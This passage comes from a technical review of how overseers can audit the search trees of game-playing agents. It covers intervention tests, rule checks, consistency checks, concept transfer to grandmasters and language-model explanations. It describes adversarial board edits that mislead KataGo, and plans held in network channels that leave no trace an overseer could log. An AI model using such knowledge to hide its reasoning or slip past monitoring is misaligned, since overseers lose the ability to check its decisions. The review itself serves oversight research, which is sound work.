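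Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) followed a single decision in more detail in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. White had a queen move that gave immediate checkmate, but the network gave it a probability of only 28.8 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for a pawn capture. They broke the network's computation into small features, switched these off one at a time and recorded how each move's probability changed. Largely separate sets of features supported the two moves. They traced the checkmating move's low probability to features that gave too much weight to a defensive role of the pawn on g2. A search tree for the same position would contain both moves' probabilities but not the features that produced them.

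According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), recent chess networks reach up to human master strength with almost no search during play, so there is hardly any search tree to examine.

### Plans in an agent without a model

The clearest example of a plan outside any tree comes from DRC, a Sokoban agent that has no learned model or search algorithm. Its recurrent network processes the board several times before each move. Bush, Chung and colleagues fitted probes to the part of the network's internal state that corresponds to each square (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The probes could predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The predictions formed routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. These routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its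 first move.

To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They then changed the agent's internal state to mark the short route as one it would not take and to point towards the long one. When they changed the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 per cent of trials and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Changes of the same size based on random probes succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of trials, respectively.

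In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in another DRC network. They found 59 channels that store future moves. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. The network's weights extend each route forwards from a box and backwards from a target, one square at a time. Where a route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps, which leaves room for an alternative. This is a form of backtracking, but it produces no nodes that an overseer could log.

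MuZero's networks could plausibly contain plans, though these findings don't show that they do. Hamrick and colleagues trained a MuZero agent on Sokoban with a DRC network as its dynamics function. If that network laid out routes the way the stand-alone DRC agent does, a single step in the search tree could contain a plan for the whole level. The researchers did not look for such plans.

### Five tests on one decision

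An overseer who can rerun the search can test how far it determined a particular action by repeating it from the same root with one thing changed and checking whether the agent still chooses that action. The overseer should switch off the root noise and take the most visited action each time, so that chance doesn't affect the comparison.

| Test | A different action indicates that | The same action indicates that |
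|---|---|---|
| Compare the final choice with the prior's favourite | The search overturned the prior | The search agreed with the prior or was too short to overturn it |
| Change the number of simulations | The choice depends on how far the search goes | The search settled on this action within the range tested |
| Give all actions at the root the same prior | The original choice needed the prior | The search values were enough |
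| Remove a branch | The choice probably depended on that branch | The branch didn't matter, or another branch was enough |
| Fix the value of one node | The choice depends on that forecast | The choice would survive an error in that forecast |

Sandmann and colleagues ran the simulation test and a version of the prior test on the puzzles that Leela's network gets wrong. They gave the full program between 1 and 2,048 nodes per search. With one node, it plays the move with the highest prior probability. They then repeated the searches with a prior taken from the second-to-last layer, leaving the values unchanged. The table shows the share of puzzles in which the program played the winning move.

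| Nodes per search | Normal prior | Prior from the layer before the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The zero is by design, since these are the puzzles that the network fails without search. In almost all of them, the search finds the move that the prior had rejected, so the tree contains a reason for the move. The prior affects the choice less as the search gets longer. Changing the prior raises the share of correct moves by about 22 percentage points at 8 nodes and by 0.2 at 2,048 nodes. The same change lowers accuracy on puzzles that the network solves without search, where the program finds 76.7 per cent of the moves with one node and 98.6 per cent with eight.

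A late change of action may also come from accumulated model errors, since a very long search can do worse than a short one.

In the example with two actions, flattening the prior shows that the agent originally chose A because of the prior. With equal priors and the same search values, A gets 18 of the 50 visits and B gets 32. The overseer should flatten the prior only at the root, because flattening it everywhere would send the search into branches that the agent seldom visits, and the new choice could then reflect bad value estimates in those branches.

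An overseer can test why an agent rejected a move by removing a branch from the search tree. Suppose a chess program rejects move B, and the overseer suspects the reason is one strong reply by the opponent. The overseer forbids that reply inside the tree and searches again. If the program now plays B, this suggests the reply was the reason. But the simulations that used to go through the forbidden reply now go elsewhere, and they may find something new. To control for this, the overseer can run a third search that allows the reply and increases the simulation budget by the number of visits the reply had received.

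When removing part of the tree doesn't change the agent's action, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose action A has two continuations that each return 0.8, while B returns 0.5. If the overseer removes either continuation, A is still worth 0.8 and the agent still plays it, so each continuation looks irrelevant. The overseer has to remove both to see that the choice of A depended on them. With ten continuations, there are 45 pairs and 1,023 possible combinations to remove, so an overseer needs some idea of which ones could replace each other.

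Changing a node's network value can have little effect, because the search uses that value only once, when it creates the node, and later simulations go on to the nodes below. If an action has 40 visits and the overseer changes one leaf from 0.8 to −0.8, the action's search value falls by 1.6 / 40 = 0.04 (without discounting). An action that was ahead by 0.10 would stay ahead, even if the whole plan led to that position. A better test is to make the node an end point with a fixed value, as AlphaZero does with checkmate. Every simulation that reaches the node then returns the new value, so the search can shift to other branches.

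These tests identify which priors, values and branches the choice depended on, but not why the network produced a prior of 0.9 or a value of 0.7. To learn that, the overseer has to change the observation or intervene inside the network, as the researchers did with Leela. In an easy decision, the action may stay the same in every test because either the prior or the values would be enough to produce it. The overseer then knows that the choice is robust, but can't single out one of them as the reason.

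## What people have found by reading search trees

An overseer can rerun a search to test a suspicion about one decision, but must first have a reason to be suspicious. A few researchers have had people read search trees, and the readers found errors, some of which were not visible in the agent's play. Nearly all of this evidence comes from agents whose nodes describe situations in terms a person can read.

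### Five inspectors and thirteen lost games

When Lam, Lin and colleagues wrote *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), they knew of no earlier systematic study of search trees as explanations. They built an agent for Tug of War, a two-player strategy game they made with the StarCraft 2 engine. Each player has one base in each of two lanes. Every 30 seconds the players buy buildings, which produce units that march down their lane and attack whatever they meet. The units are marines, immortals and banelings, and each type beats one of the others. A player wins by destroying either enemy base.

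Like MuZero, the agent searches with a learned model, but its model predicts named quantities, including the health of each base, the number of buildings of each type, and the number of units in each quarter of a lane. The search looks two rounds ahead. It pairs 20 of the agent's actions with 10 of the opponent's in the first round and 5 with 3 in the second, for up to 3,200 predicted states per decision. The agent takes the action with the best result against the opponent's strongest reply and does not use visit counts.

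The inspectors were three of the system's main software developers and two of the agent's designers. They spent about four hours on 13 games that the agent had lost. The early decisions told them little, because almost every action had the same predicted chance of winning. They had more success just before a sudden fall in that prediction, and at decisions where it varied visibly between actions. The errors they found included these:

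- A base with almost no health left gained health in the next predicted state, although damage in this game is permanent.
- The opponent had two immortals on the field without any building that produces them.
- Both players spent their money in the top lane, yet the predicted number of marines in the bottom lane depended on what they bought.
- The search continued after the agent's base had fallen to about zero health, and predicted some chance of winning from there.
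- Two nearly identical sequences of actions led to nearly identical states, but the agent expected to destroy the top base in one and the bottom base in the other.

MuZero's search also continues past the end of a game. Here the inspectors could see it happen, because the node listed the base's health.

The team then wrote a script to look for rising health in every tree from six lost games. In four of those games, shortly before losing, the agent predicted that a base's health would rise, sometimes by more than 10 per cent.

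These inspectors had built the agent, so they had a good idea of where it might fail. They read only lost games and did not test whether any of the errors they found had caused a loss. There is also no estimate of how many errors they missed. Lam and colleagues compare unguided reading of such trees to looking for a needle in a haystack, and wanted a measure of how much of a tree someone has already checked.

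### Rules for a hundred thousand predictions

A year later, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Value*, replaced reading node by node with rules, an approach they adapted from the testing of language software. The inspector writes down a condition that should never hold, and a program searches all the stored trees for it. Some rules concern a single state, such as "immortals on the field, but no building that produces them". Others compare a state with the next one:

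health of the enemy's top base (next) − health of the enemy's top base (now) > 5.

Symmetry rules compare the predictions for an input and an altered version of it. For instance, if the inspector swaps the two lanes, the predicted units should swap lanes too.

The developers of an agent that won 80 to 90 per cent of its games examined the search trees from one game it lost. The trees for the game's 29 decisions contained 103,520 predicted steps.

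| Condition that should never hold | Matches | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy's top base gains health | 26,540 | Almost every decision after the second |
| The enemy's base loses health, though the agent has no buildings to produce attackers | 6,311 | The first five decisions |
| The agent's own top base gains health | 2,403 | Five decisions |
| Immortals without a building that produces them | 663 | Three decisions, with 611 matches in the last |
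| Banelings without a building that produces them | 2 | The second decision |

The first error alone made about a quarter of the predicted steps impossible, in an agent that usually won. A match proves that a prediction is wrong, but not that the wrong prediction changed the agent's choice.

The difference between immortals and banelings fits what He and colleagues found in MuZero, whose models are worst at predicting the results of actions the agent rarely takes. This agent bought banelings more often than immortals, and the developers suggest that it learned more about banelings as a result.

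Lam and colleagues then recruited seven graduate students who had taken a course on reinforcement learning but had never seen the game or the agent. After a 30-minute tutorial, the students spent the rest of a two-hour session writing 126 rules. Of these, 98 followed from the rules of the game, so any match was a real error. Another 12 described things that should rarely happen, so a match was worth checking. The other 16 were based on a misunderstanding of the game, and an overseer who trusted them would have reported faults that did not exist.

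About two thirds of the 110 usable rules were original, and the students adapted the rest from examples they had seen. More than half of the rules concerned cause and effect. One student wrote that an agent whose top base has no health left should have no chance of winning in that lane. The agent's predictions broke this rule, which surprised the researchers, although the inspectors in the earlier study had found a similar error. The same student proposed a check that the team had not thought of, which was that the enemy's base should lose health if the agent has banelings and the opponent has bought no buildings for immortals.

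The study is good evidence that newcomers can quickly write valid checks for an agent they don't know. It is weaker evidence about how much they discover, because it counts and sorts the rules but doesn't count the distinct new errors those rules exposed. It also has no comparison group of people who only watched replays.

Rules of this kind catch only impossible predictions. If the model predicts four marines when there will be six, the rules don't flag the error, because four marines is a possible outcome. Both studies also looked only for errors in the agent's predictions and did not try to find out what the agent was pursuing.

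### Checks that need no readable states

Both studies depend on nodes that list named quantities. Lam and colleagues say this excludes MuZero, because no method reliably translates its hidden states into such quantities. A decoder could produce a picture of each node, but if the picture showed a broken rule, the decoder might have caused the error. Other checks use only actions, rewards, values and the real observation at the root. Researchers have tried several of them on programs related to AlphaZero and MuZero.

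Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr's *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compared the values that Leela Chess Zero gives to positions that should be worth the same. Leela searched 400 nodes for each position, and its values run from −1 to 1.

| Positions compared | Number tested | Values differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A board without pawns, and the same board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
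| Before and after the move that Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| A position, and the same position with the players' sides exchanged | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Large disagreements were rare but easy to recognize. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent and recommended a rook move. After that move, the estimate fell to 0 per cent because White could force checkmate. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. When a check fails, at least one of the two values must be wrong, but the check doesn't identify which.

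Whatever the hidden states contain, an overseer of MuZero could mirror the real observation at the root, run the search again, and compare the values and visit counts from the two searches. But passing this test would show little, since the delivery robot with two mirror-image corridors would pass even if its model contained no vase.

A related check is to change something that shouldn't matter. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) describes an attack that adds one or two stones to a Go board in places where they can't affect the result. In one position, two such stones made KataGo, searching with 50 simulations, switch from a move on the edge of the board to one ten rows away in the same column. With two added stones, the attack misled networks without search more than 90 per cent of the time and agents with 50 simulations more than 58 per cent. Because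 the attack looks for edits that work, these figures don't show how often a random edit would change the move. Whoever runs the check has to know enough about Go to tell that the edit is irrelevant, but doesn't have to read a hidden state.

The third check uses the numbers along a single imagined path. An agent with a model and a value function can forecast the return from the root in several ways, depending on how many steps it unrolls before it relies on the network value:

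v̂ₖ = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ v(sₖ).

If the model and the values are accurate, and the path follows the agent's usual behaviour, these forecasts should agree. Suppose the network values at the root and the next two nodes are 8, 9 and 5, with no rewards on the way and γ = 0.9. The forecasts are then 8, 8.1 and 4.05. Their standard deviation is 1.9, which suggests a problem at or before the second step.

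Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested this measure on Muesli, an agent with a MuZero-type model. In five video games, the forecasts agreed closely on levels from training and less closely on new levels. The disagreement on new levels shrank as the agent trained on more levels. An overseer can therefore use the measure as a warning that an agent is in an unfamiliar situation.

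Agreement between forecasts is weaker evidence, because forecasts can be consistent and wrong, as KataGo's were against its adversary. The check can also raise a false alarm when a path includes a bad move, because the value should fall after that move. To check a rejected branch, an overseer can therefore start from the node after the rejected action and follow the actions the agent would choose from there.

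| Rule | Can an overseer check it in plain MuZero? |
|---|---|
| A base cannot gain health | No, because nothing in the hidden state is labelled as health |
| A unit needs a building that produces it | No, for the same reason |
| Swapping the lanes should swap the prediction | Only for actions, rewards and values |
| An irrelevant edit should not change the choice | Yes, by editing the observation at the root |
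| Forecasts along a path should agree | Yes, from the logged rewards and network values |
| A lost game should have no chance of a win | Only if a simulator replays the actions and reports that the game is over |

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's lines

To find an error in a search tree, a reader needs some idea of the correct prediction. When the agent is better at the game than the reader, the tree may contain good ideas that the reader doesn't recognize. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such ideas in chess and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

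They represent a concept as a vector v, a direction in the internal activations of AlphaZero's network. AlphaZero searches from a position, and the researchers take the path it prefers and a path with a clearly lower value or visit count. The network's activations at step t are z⁺ₜ on the preferred path and z⁻ₜ on the other. An optimization program then looks for the v with the smallest sum of absolute entries that satisfies

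v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

A vector of zeros would satisfy this inequality as written, so a working version has to require some minimum gap. For plans that avoid something, the inequality points the other way. The researchers add more rejected paths that branch off one or more moves later, which narrows down the possible vectors.

This method uses the search tree's ranking of paths, instead of human labels, to identify good plans. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, the researchers chose positions in which two versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves.

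The researchers discarded most of the resulting vectors. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20 per cent of the relevant positions. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder, keeping only vectors that they could reconstruct better from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games.

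Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied the lines AlphaZero had calculated for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
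| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply at least 0.3 if each concept is treated as one observation. The average gain is still more than twice this larger standard error.

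The cause of the gain is less clear. The study had no control group that studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated concepts, so practice, easier puzzles or a greater willingness to consider strange moves could account for part of it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the last possibility, but think players at this level look for unusual moves anyway. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

One puzzle shows how a line of moves can explain why a move is good, which a high value alone does not. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. In AlphaZero's line, the bishop first goes to g5, Black attacks it by advancing a pawn to h6, and it retreats to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn move has weakened Black's king. Later in the line, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White stands better after this sacrifice only because the pawn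 is on h6, and would otherwise be lost.

The grandmasters saw positions and moves, but no names or descriptions of the concepts. The researchers wrote the verbal descriptions and warn that these may not capture the full idea. The scores measure how well people predict AlphaZero's choices, which is useful for oversight even if the people can't explain how they do it. The vector might represent something simpler than a plan. The preferred path leads to better positions, so a direction that only tracks how good a position is could pass the first stage. The teaching test offers some protection against this, because earlier versions of AlphaZero learned faster from a concept's positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

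Schut and colleagues did not try the method on MuZero's hidden states, but in principle it could run on them, since it needs only activations and a preference between paths. The root positions would still make puzzles that people could read.

### Explanations written from the tree's numbers

Grandmasters can interpret a line of chess moves without help. For other readers, some researchers use programs to turn the numbers in a search tree into sentences.

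Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, used fixed rules and templates to explain moves in Ludii, a system with over 1,400 games. Their program uses classical tree search with rollouts and no neural network. It also draws on extra statistics that common variants of the search collect, such as whether a move leads to a proven win, or how well a move does on average when a player makes it at any later point. An explanation based on a proven win relies on a fact about the game rather than an estimate.

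In a less reassuring example from Gomoku, the program ran 4,671 simulations and chose a move with 1,111 visits and an estimated 55 per cent chance of winning. The explanation lists 89 other moves as highly likely wins, including one with an estimate of 100 per cent, and gives that move's slightly lower score on one of the extra statistics as the reason for the choice. The 100 per cent estimate probably came from a few lucky rollouts, because the search would have visited the move many more times if it had kept winning. The tree does contain that estimate, but calling the move a "highly likely" win overstates how certain it is.

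Kowalski and colleagues present worked examples like this one. They did not test whether the explanations were accurate or whether readers understood them.

In May 2026, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues replaced the templates with a language model, Llama 3.3, in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*. The language model works out which state and action a user's plain-language question is about, then writes an answer from the recorded search. They tested the system with 21 questions about FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. The language model identified the right state in 20 cases and the right action in 15.

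The researchers checked whether each answer mentioned the agent's choice, the action in the question and some evidence about risk. Fifteen of the 21 answers passed. Because this test only checks which topics an answer covers, an answer can pass with the facts wrong. For example, the paper's sample answer gives the risk of moving down as 34.1 per cent in one paragraph and 78.4 per cent in another. It also leaves out one of the four possible moves, and it attributes the agent's rejection of the others partly to their risk. That explanation would need evidence from the recorded search that risk affected the choice separately from value.

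The researchers criticize the answer's length and the missing move, but don't mention the contradictory figures. They also didn't have users rate the answers, so the study measured neither whether the answers were faithful to the search nor whether they satisfied readers. A stricter test would compare every number in an answer with the log, then alter the log and see whether the answer changes to match. Llama 3.3 was far behind the best language models when the paper appeared. A stronger model would probably copy figures more reliably, but it could still give a plausible reason that played no part in the search.

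If a user asks about an action that the search hardly tried, the system can also extend the tree by running more simulations from that node before the language model answers. This is a sensible way to find out what the action would have led to, but the agent made its decision without those simulations, so an answer to "why didn't it go left?" has to keep them separate from the original record. If the search visited "left" twice and the system adds 500 visits, the user can learn about the action from the average over all 502, but only the first two can help explain why the agent passed it over.
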